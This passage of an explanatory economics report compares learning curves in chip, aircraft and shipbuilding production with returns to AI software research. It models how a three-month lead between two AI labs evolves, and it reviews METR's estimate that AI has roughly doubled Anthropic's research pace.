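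| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The average barely changes, but the estimates for the last three generations change a lot. Cumulative output and time rise together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Irwin and Klenow also cite a 1992 study by Gruber that found no significant learning for DRAMs after accounting for time and current output. A later analysis of DRAM makers, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, finds smaller learning effects when it allows for firms making several products at once.

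Even where experience lowers costs, producing more may not be enough by itself. Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) finds that the learning curve in chipmaking is the result of deliberate work to raise the share of usable chips and cut costs, not an incidental by-product of production. A firm that cuts its price to win more sales therefore gets more chances to learn, but it still has to pay engineers to make use of them.

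A 20% fall in unit cost per doubling of cumulative output seems a reasonable central estimate of the observed curve. It is probably too high as an estimate of how much extra sales alone reduce a firm's cost, since equipment, engineering effort and the passage of time account for some of the fall.

### How fast does know-how disappear?

To measure forgetting, economists usually replace cumulative output with a stock of experience that shrinks over time:

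experience this month = (1 − loss rate) × experience last month + this month's output

Estimates of how much know-how is lost each month run from 4% to 25%. The high estimate comes from the Liberty shipyards, where Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that cumulative output greatly overstated how much know-how lasted. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) gives the low estimate, based on the labour Lockheed used to build its L-1011 airliner.

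These rates have very different effects on a head start. Suppose the leader has 300 units of experience and the laggard has 100. With a progress ratio of 0.80, the leader's cost is 30% lower. If both firms then make 10 units a month for a year, the results are:

| Monthly loss rate | Share of the original experience left | Leader's cost advantage after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 19% |
| 4% | 61% | 17% |
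| 25% | 3% | 4% |

If a firm loses 25% of its experience a month and produces at a steady rate, its stock of experience settles at four months of output, however much it made before. Its cost then depends on its current output, and a leader can keep its advantage only by continuing to outsell its rival. At a loss rate of 4% a month, the stock settles at 25 months of output, so an early lead matters for longer.

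The shipyard estimate of forgetting may be far too high. Thompson's *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) rebuilt the data from original records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. The better data allowed the paper to control for changes in the ships each yard was building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design needs more labour per ship for a while, which can look like forgetting.

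This disagreement matters a lot for the models in which firms can forget. At a forgetting rate of 0.0275 in those models, a firm loses about 2% to 3% of its know-how per period, and at 0.08, about 3% to 8%. If a period is a month, the aircraft estimate of 4% is in the range where one firm can stay ahead for a very long time. If the true rate is zero, forgetting can't protect a leader.

Forgetting probably also depends on how a firm stores its knowledge. The car plant could replace its workers without losing most of what they had learned. But Hatch and Mowery find that chipmakers lose some know-how when they move a new process out of the factory where they developed it, because part of the knowledge is specific to that factory.

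### How much do rivals learn?

Irwin and Klenow measure spillovers by letting a rival's output count towards a firm's experience at a reduced rate:

experience = own output + a × other domestic output + b × foreign output

If a and b are 0, firms learn only from their own output. If both are 1, a firm learns as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, and a head start gives no cost advantage. The estimates average 0.28 for a and 0.32 for b, so a firm learns a little over three times as much from one of its own chips as from a rival's. Whether the rival is in the same country makes no clear difference. In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) also finds significant spillovers for EPROMs, another type of memory chip, though firms still learn mostly from their own production.

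In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024, revised February 2026), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues study more recent production of logic and other non-memory chips. They use 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, given by companies that design chips and pay factories called foundries to make them. The survey records prices, quantities and the foundry's country but not the foundry's name, so their model treats each country as a single supplier.

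The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which sources of learning the model includes. When a foundry is assumed to learn only from its own output of the same technology, cost falls by 4.5% per doubling. Including learning from its other technologies raises the estimate to 12.4%, and adding foreign spillovers raises it to 22.3%. In this last version, a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of foreign output.

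The estimate rises so much because latecomers' prices start low. When Chinese foundries began making 90-nanometre chips, they charged much less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had charged at the start, and their prices then fell slowly. That slow decline looks like weak learning unless the estimate accounts for spillovers, in which case the low starting price reflects what the earlier producers had already worked out.

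Subsidies could also explain a low starting price. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages and for each country's average level of subsidy, but they can't rule out extra support early on. They consider such support less likely to be the whole explanation because latecomers from several other countries show the same pattern.

Argote and colleagues also found that wartime shipyards that started later were more productive from the beginning, but once a yard was operating, it no longer seemed to learn from the others. If this is typical, spillovers do more to help a newcomer get started than to help an established laggard keep closing the gap.

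To see what spillovers do to a lead, suppose that one firm has made 15 million chips, another has made 5 million and the rest of the industry has made 80 million. The table shows how much lower the leader's unit cost is than the laggard's:

| | Irwin and Klenow's averages | Goldberg and colleagues' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost per doubling | 20% | 22% |
| Value of a rival's chip compared with one's own | 0.30 | 0.14 |
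| Leader's cost advantage without spillovers | 30% | 33% |
| With spillovers between the two firms | 16% | 25% |
| With spillovers from the whole industry | 6% | 13% |

Each spillover is small, but the rest of the industry has made so many chips that the spillovers together close most of the gap. The calculation leaves out what firms learn from making other types of chip.

Neither study tracks how know-how passes between firms. Engineers may change jobs, firms may license technology, and equipment makers may improve their machines with one customer and then sell them to another. Irwin and Klenow looked at partners in joint ventures and found no sign that they learned more from each other than from other firms, though the estimates were imprecise. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that suppliers and customers carry much of the knowledge between foundries. They stress that this transfer depends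 on firms' choices and that a firm or country can lose access to the knowledge. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

### Spillovers and the motive to cut prices

Spillovers also change how firms set prices. When some of what a firm learns reaches its rivals, a head start gives it a smaller cost advantage, so it has less reason to sell cheaply to gain experience. The classic analysis is Ghemawat and Spence's *Learning Curve Spillovers and Market Performance* (1985).

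The earlier illustration in which cost falls only once, after a firm's first sale, shows both effects. Suppose that each sale now also has some chance of teaching the other firm:

| Chance that a sale also teaches the rival | Price for the first sale | Leader's chance of winning while ahead | Average number of buyers before the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.57 | 52% | 2.1 |
| 30% | 11.05 | 60% | 1.7 |
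| 100% | 12.00 | Neither firm gets ahead | – |

If the rival always learns too, winning the first sale has no future value, and both firms charge the ordinary price of 12. If the rival learns 30% of the time, both firms still cut the price, but only by about two-thirds as much as they would if the rival never learned.

The leader is more likely to win each sale when there are some spillovers. The laggard may learn from the leader's next sale anyway, so it has less reason to accept a low margin to win that sale. But the laggard still catches up sooner on average than it would without spillovers, so a leader's high share of current sales doesn't necessarily mean its lead is safe.

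Goldberg and colleagues estimate how much foundries hold down their prices to gain experience. Without this motive, typical prices would be about 9% higher in Taiwan but only 2% to 6% higher elsewhere. They explain that TSMC, Taiwan's main foundry and the industry leader, has the most to gain from its own experience when it is first to a new technology, while its followers can learn from what it has done. But Japan was also early in the technologies they examine, and it has the smallest estimated effect.

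### Did the leaders last?

Lockheed's L-1011 shows the risk of selling below cost to gain experience. For almost all of the airliner's 14-year production run, Lockheed sold it for less than it then cost to build one more. The company lost about $2.5 billion, not counting development costs, and then stopped making airliners.

Benkard (2000), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, modelled whether pricing below current cost could make sense for aircraft makers. Firms in the model sell differentiated aircraft, learn and forget, and decide when to enter or leave the market. The model can explain both the long periods of pricing below current cost and the small number of producers. In the model, the market delivers only about 10% less total benefit than an ideal planner would, and limiting the largest firm's share would make things worse. Besanko and colleagues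 found a similarly small loss in their general model.

The aircraft market became concentrated, but the early producers didn't keep all of it. McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Airbus, which delivered its first aircraft in 1974, started with no production experience and became Boeing's equal. European governments helped to finance Airbus, so its success doesn't show that a late entrant could have caught up without government support.

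Leadership in memory chips was even less secure. Irwin and Klenow report that seven firms entered and five left between the 16K and 64K generations, and that four entered and three left before the next generation. Of their 32 firms, only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments made all seven generations, although production of the seventh had barely begun when the data ended. Intel, an early leader in DRAMs, left the business in 1985.

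Experience with one generation of chips often did little to help with the next. Irwin and Klenow find an economically meaningful benefit in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. Because a new generation arrived every few years, a leader repeatedly had to start learning almost from the beginning.

Other research finds that more experience carries over. Gruber finds that learning passes between generations of EPROMs throughout the period studied. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry learns 18% as much from another technology as from the one it is producing. If the leader has made 1,000 units of older technologies and the laggard has made 200, the leader's cost would be about 44% lower when a new technology begins, leaving out spillovers between the firms. After each has made 1,000 units of the new technology, the difference would be 5%. A lead carried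 over from an earlier generation therefore helps most at the start, when the leader can use it to win the first customers and the experience that comes with them.

Politics also affected who led. In 1986, the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that restricted Japanese chip output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that, for 64K and 256K chips, the agreement's effect was like a 25% increase in Japanese firms' costs. With a progress ratio of 0.80, losing half their experience would raise their costs by the same amount.

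In their research on DRAMs, Siebert and Zulehner describe other industries in which more than a hundred firms enter and only a handful survive a later shake-out. Early entrants survive at much higher rates. Learning by doing could explain this, but so could the advantage of spreading research costs over more production, so the pattern alone can't show that experience protected them.

Leads in chips can also last a long time. Samsung started making DRAM in the 1980s, after Japanese and American firms had made several generations of it. By the early 1990s it was the largest producer, and it kept that position for about three decades.

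## Does a lab's research productivity behave like a learning curve?

Aircraft and chip makers gain experience mainly by making products that customers buy, while an AI lab gains it mainly by doing research. Economists' usual equation for research contains a learning curve, and the curve for AI software may be much steeper than a typical factory's. But two differences from manufacturing change what happens to a lab's lead. A lab whose AI does the research gains experience faster as the AI improves, and it doesn't have to win sales from a rival to gain that experience.

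### From research effort to a learning curve

"Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including algorithms, training methods and data. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a lab gets from a fixed amount of computing power. If it doubles, the lab can run twice as many copies of the same system on the same chips.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the standard research equation:

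dS/dt = a × E^λ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, E is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for losses from parallel work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is lower, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort always adds the same amount to S, so the percentage gain halves each time S doubles.

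Without losses from parallel work, adding up the progress over time gives

S = constant × X^(1/β)

where X is all the research effort so far. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times S doubles when X doubles. In this equation r = λ/β, which is just 1/β when λ is 1.

The computing power that a lab needs for a fixed amount of AI work is proportional to 1/S. Treating this as the unit cost gives

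unit cost = constant × X^(−r)

This is the earlier learning-curve formula, with research effort in place of units produced. The progress ratio is therefore 2^(−r):

| Returns to software research (r) | Progress ratio | Fall in cost per doubling of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.23 | 0.85 | 15% |
| 0.51 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% |

Most factory curves are in the first three rows. For AI software, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The median corresponds to a progress ratio of about 0.44.

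The steepness of the two kinds of curve isn't directly comparable, because experience is measured by production in one and by research in the other. If a product's cost halves while cumulative production grows eightfold and cumulative research effort only doubles, the progress ratio is 0.79 for production and 0.50 for research. In the case of chips, Irwin and Klenow found that a memory chip's cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of production. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the cost of computing power has halved roughly five to seven times with each doubling of cumulative research spending, though these figures may be somewhat too high.

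Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses experience curves as indirect evidence for the research equation. People usually attribute these curves to learning by doing rather than deliberate research, but Forethought thinks the underlying principle is probably similar. For solar panels and transistors, production and research spending both grew exponentially, so either could explain the falling costs.

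In AI, research effort and computing power grew together, so their effects are hard to separate, as are those of experience and time in the chip data. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent return to research may come from more computing power.

### How a lab gains experience

When AI does the research, effort grows with the lab's own efficiency, because better software lets the same chips do more research.

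Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1.

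A factory has a weaker feedback loop, in which lower costs allow lower prices, which attract more customers. If memory chips get 20% cheaper to make and the price falls by the same percentage, Irwin and Klenow's figure for demand implies that sales rise by about 49%. But the next doubling of experience requires twice as many chips as the last one, so it takes about a third longer.

The table compares this with a lab whose AI does all the research, again assuming no losses from parallel work:

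| | Cost after experience doubles | Rate of gaining experience | Time until experience doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 80% of previous | 1.49 times as fast | 34% longer |
| AI lab, r = 2/3 | 63% | 1.59 times as fast | 26% longer |
| AI lab, r = 1 | 50% | 2 times as fast | The same |
| AI lab, r = 2 | 25% | 4 times as fast | 50% shorter |

So progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. This can happen without new customers, as long as the lab can afford to keep its computers running.

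The feedback does little if the curve is as flat as a typical factory's. Suppose r is 0.23, which corresponds to a progress ratio of 0.85. With a constant number of human researchers, ten times as many years of research would make the software about 1.7 times as efficient. With AI doing all the research, that factor would be about 2 in the long run. At an r of 0.8, which is still below 1, the factors are about 6 and 10,000. A lab can therefore gain a lot from the feedback even if its growth rate keeps falling.

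Today's labs still use human researchers, which weakens the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general condition that also covers partial automation. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises total research effort by s%. Without losses from parallel work, their condition for progress to speed up by itself becomes

s × r > 1

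With full automation, s is 1, so r has to exceed 1. If s is 0.5, r has to exceed 2. The value of s can be much lower than the share of tasks that AI does. If AI does 90% of the tasks but the lab has to wait for people to finish the rest, better software may hardly increase total effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for progress to speed up by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

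### Two labs three months apart

Suppose that two identical labs have fully automated their research and share nothing with each other. Each starts with a software efficiency of 1 and a continuous growth rate of 100% a year, which would multiply efficiency by 2.72 in a year if it stayed constant. One lab starts three months before the other. The numbers are illustrative and assume no losses from parallel work. Efficiency after t years is

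S = (1 − kt)^(−1/k), where k = 1 − 1/r

When r is 1, this becomes ordinary exponential growth, e^t. The table shows both labs at three moments, counting from the leader's start:

| | 0.25 years | 1 year | 1.75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2: leader and laggard | 1.31 and 1.00 | 4.00 and 2.56 | 64 and 16 |
| r = 2: ratio gap | 1.31 | 1.56 | 4.00 |
| r = 1: leader and laggard | 1.28 and 1.00 | 2.72 and 2.12 | 5.75 and 4.48 |
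| r = 1: ratio gap | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| r = 2/3: leader and laggard | 1.27 and 1.00 | 2.25 and 1.89 | 3.52 and 3.06 |
| r = 2/3: ratio gap | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.15 |

The time lag is three months in every case, because the laggard follows the same path as the leader, three months later. The ratio gap is the factor by which the leader has improved in the past three months. It widens over time when r is 2, because the leader's growth keeps speeding up, and narrows when r is 2/3, because growth slows.

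Whether the leader started earlier or began with better software doesn't matter. When r is 2, a lab whose software starts at 1.31 while its rival's is at 1.00 has the same lead as one that started from 1.00 three months earlier.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes the same effect for national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the ratio rises, and the larger economy can end up with almost all of the combined output. The main objection, which Forethought takes seriously, is that the smaller economy can copy the larger one's technology.

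A lead can also grow in absolute terms while the ratio and the time lag stay the same. In the table, when r is 1, the difference in efficiency grows this way from 0.28 to 1.27. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether a leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, similarly distinguishes a lead in ideas from a lead in clock time. In its model, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use, and the leader's lead in ideas grows if all projects keep their ideas secret.

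### How much depends on the measure

The ratio gap depends on the scale used to measure AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Suppose an AI benchmark adds one point for each doubling of software efficiency. At an r of 1, the leader would always be 0.36 points ahead, but the ratio of its score to the laggard's would keep shrinking. The three-month lag is the same on either scale.

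Measuring "software efficiency" requires a judgement about how to count improvements in ability. Davidson and Houlden convert them into the number of extra copies that would speed up research equally. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about as much as quadrupling the number of copies. By that estimate, a lab with a 1.3-fold advantage in training efficiency would have about a 1.7-fold (1.3²) advantage in software.

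*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, its output on those tasks per unit of computing power. The paper argues that a single number can't capture both, because such a number implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. A factory's learning curve mostly avoids this problem because the product stays roughly the same. But a leading lab's extra three months might bring a skill that the laggard can't replace with any number of copies of its own AI.

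The speed of the changes in the table also depends on the simplifying assumptions. Davidson and Houlden let researchers get in each other's way and need computing power for experiments. They summarize both effects in a number p. Doubling the amount of research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, and their median for p is 0.3, so the pace rises by only about 23%. Each doubling of software then takes

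2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. With an r of 2, that is 71% as long if p is 1, as in the two-lab example, and 90% as long if p is 0.3.

With p at 0.3, the ratio gap at the same three moments goes from 1.29 to 1.33 to 1.39 when r is 2, and from 1.28 to 1.25 to 1.22 when r is 2/3. The gap still widens when r is above 1 and narrows when r is below 1, but much more slowly. The time lag is also three months.

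### Why one lab's research doesn't hold back the other's

In the pricing models, only the firm that makes a sale gains experience from it. If one buyer arrives each month and the leader wins 60% of sales, the leader makes its fifteenth sale after 25 months on average, and the laggard after 37.5. The leader makes its thirtieth sale after 50 months and the laggard after 75, so the lag doubles from 12.5 months to 25.

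With a progress ratio of 0.85, the leader's cost stays about 9% lower until the leader reaches the bottom of the curve and the cost gap starts to close. The time lag between the factories therefore grows, while the leader's cost advantage stays constant or shrinks. For two labs with an r above 1, the time lag stays constant while the gap between them, measured as a ratio, grows.

One lab's experiments, however, don't leave fewer for the other to run. Both labs can discover the same improvement, and the leader can't slow the laggard's research just by doing more of its own. The research equation therefore has no counterpart to the advantage-denying motive.

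If two labs are otherwise identical, the time lag between them can therefore change only through links such as leaks, revenue, computing power and staff. Leaks help the follower directly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, models a follower that advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by picking up the leader's knowledge.

Computing power and staff make research partly rival, because two labs can't use the same chip or employ the same engineer at once. Suppose that two labs with the same software start automated research at the same time, but one has half as much computing power. If progress is proportional to computing power, the smaller lab follows the same path at half the speed, so it takes two years to reach the level that the larger lab reaches in one, whatever the value of r. By then it is a year behind, and the lag would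 keep growing.

Revenue pays for a lab's chips and staff, and selling to customers might also improve its AI directly. In a model by RAND, an American research organization, wider use improves the developer's technology through learning by doing. To the extent that this happens, a lab is more like a factory, and its sales can deprive a rival of experience.

| | Pricing models | Lab whose AI does the research |
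|---|---|---|
| Source of experience | Sales, which customers limit | Research effort, which grows with the lab's own efficiency and computing power |
| Rivalry over it | A sale to one firm is lost to the other | None over the research itself, but labs compete for chips, staff and customers |
| Bottom of the curve | A fixed number of units, often small | A limit to software efficiency, at an unknown and perhaps very large distance |
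| Forgetting | None in the basic model, but can protect a leader when added | None in the research equation |
| Spillovers | Usually none, although the chip studies find them | None in the two-lab example, but any leak shortens the lag |
| Role of price | Decides who gains the next unit of experience | Affects research only indirectly, mainly through revenue |

Leaving out forgetting seems more reasonable for a lab than for a wartime shipyard. A lab can store its code and trained models, and every new copy of a model starts with the same skills. But people still carry some know-how in their heads, and a researcher who leaves may take it to a rival. If that happens to the leading lab, its lead shrinks both through forgetting and because the know-how spills over to the rival.

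A lab that falls behind keeps its software and can continue its research, so forgetting doesn't protect the leader as it can in the model of Besanko and colleagues. But the lab has no direct equivalent of the low price that lets a laggard catch up in Cabral and Riordan's model. Accepting a lower margin gives it more research experience only if the extra customers bring in revenue or useful data.

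Athey and Schmutzler's investment framework is a closer match. In it, the leader's research can still affect the laggard, because a better rival may lower the profit the laggard expects from investing. If the laggard then spends less on computing power, its time lag will grow even though the leader has taken none of its knowledge.

### How far away is the bottom of the curve?

Software can't improve forever, since no algorithm could do a human expert's work on a pocket calculator. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. These limits are like the bottom of a factory's learning curve. A lagging lab could catch up with the leader there if both face the same limits.

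Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first fully automate AI research, its training efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They reach this range in two steps, both of which involve a lot of guesswork.

The first step compares AI training with human learning, assuming that training such an AI would take about 10^28 computing operations, while the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 over 30 years of learning. That suggests a gap of four orders of magnitude, which is widened to a range of two to six because both numbers are uncertain.

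The second step estimates how far human learning is from the best possible. People see little data for the size of their brains, and they spend only part of their time on relevant material. Brains also have physical constraints that computers lack, such as being unable to copy what one part has learned directly into another. Multiplying estimates for these and other factors gives a further 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and may count some gains twice.

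Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the gains they project would far exceed any in the historical record. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or just under three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's range is for getting better AI from a fixed amount of training, and they think the room for getting the same AI from less training could be much smaller.

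In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 2, it reaches 1 halfway to the limit, measured in doublings, but if it starts at 1.2, it gets there after a sixth of the distance. Growth can therefore start slowing long before software nears its limit.

Applying this rule to the two labs shows what happens to the lead. Suppose that the limit is 20 doublings away, a factor of about a million, that r starts at 2, and that p is 0.3. Both labs again start with a growth rate of 100% a year, and the laggard is three months behind:

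| Years since the leader started | Leader's doublings so far | r | Leader's growth rate per year | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 104% | 1.29 |
| 4.7 | 10 | 1.0 | 189% | 1.60 |
| 7.4 | 16 | 0.4 | 98% | 1.29 |
| 9.7 | 18 | 0.2 | 35% | 1.10 |

The ratio gap widens until r falls to 1, then gradually disappears. The laggard is still three months behind at the end, but by then the leader barely improves in three months. In the pricing models too, the laggard catches up because the leader runs out of things to learn. A lab that is behind may have to wait a long time to catch up this way, and its disadvantage will peak before it does.

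The pace of progress may also have a limit. In the research equation, each improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but a lab has to design, train and test a new system first. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the delay shrinks toward zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay before better AI makes research more productive.

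Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If a generation takes three months, a lab three months behind is one generation behind. The ratio gap then equals the improvement per generation, so it stays at 1.3 if each generation is 30% better than the last. Labs could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that they could do so indefinitely.

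Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaces human researchers, settle at a faster exponential rate once the generation time stops shrinking, and then slow as software nears its limit. The ratio gap between two labs three months apart would widen, level off and then shrink. If automation raised the growth rate from 100% to 400% a year, for instance, the gap would widen from 1.28 to 2.72 and stay there until growth slowed. Ord warns that a wider gap between labs only a few months apart makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

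The two labs may have different limits, however. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best that a type of algorithm or chip can do, the available training data, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. A laggard with worse data or chips than the leader could reach its own limit and still be behind, while a laggard using a different approach with a higher limit could overtake the leader.

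## How much has AI raised the productivity of AI research so far?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is improving its AI about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and its own AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached this estimate after spending eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026.

We can't tell from a doubled pace whether progress will keep speeding up by itself. Once AI does all the research, that will depend on whether r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Estimates of r come from older data and fall on both sides of 1.

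### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. If both grew at steady rates,

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Research effort is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill try two proxies for it in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. One is the number of papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for these fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held research back.

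The second stand-in combines OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew about 3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight because they think labs spend roughly that share of their research money on it. With that weighting, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96.

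Both stand-ins leave out research done elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, for example, which owe a lot to computer vision research. Academic effort probably grew more slowly than effort at the labs, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill have only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they have to assume steady progress.

A more serious problem is that experiments need chips as well as researchers. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight in research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises that effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill say to divide r by three in that case, which lowers the range of 1.2 to 1.9 to about 0.4 to 0.6. Even if researchers and computing power mattered equally, the range would be 0.6 to 0.95, still below 1.

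Forethought concluded in 2025 that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. The historical data are too rough to confirm or rule this out. The answer depends mostly on how much a chip shortage would slow a lab with plenty of AI researchers.

### Coding speed and research speed

Most early measurements were of coding. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared several of them. A METR study of developers working with and without AI found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR considers this too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average multiplier of 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a multiplier of 1.7 for all the labour that goes into AI research.

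Surveys like Anthropic's are weak evidence. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier Anthropic survey, from November 2025, heavy users' estimates of their speedup had a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. *wunan's Shortform* reported these figures on the forum LessWrong, where a reader replied that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

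Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If coding took half of a researcher's week, making it instantaneous would only double how much work they get through, because everything else would take as long as before. Readers made a similar point in response to an essay by Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to infer the speed-up of Anthropic's research from how much code it produces. One of them reported testing more product ideas at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before.

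The labs' own figures on automation also need careful interpretation. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. If the 26% refers to working time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, each person would get only about 1.35 times as much done. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with that 74%.

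### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and AI use. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

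Twice as many points per year means twice the pace of research only if each point takes a similar amount of progress. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure METR calls very uncertain.

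Causes other than AI's help with research might also explain the acceleration in AI capabilities. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. METR found that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

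The trend is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone also fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Including the newest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. In August it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

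A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

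Other labs have published less. OpenAI and Google report that they use AI in almost all of their technical work, but neither statement includes an estimate of the speed-up. A 2026 joint statement, which Clark of Anthropic reprinted, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

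If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, explains why in two steps.

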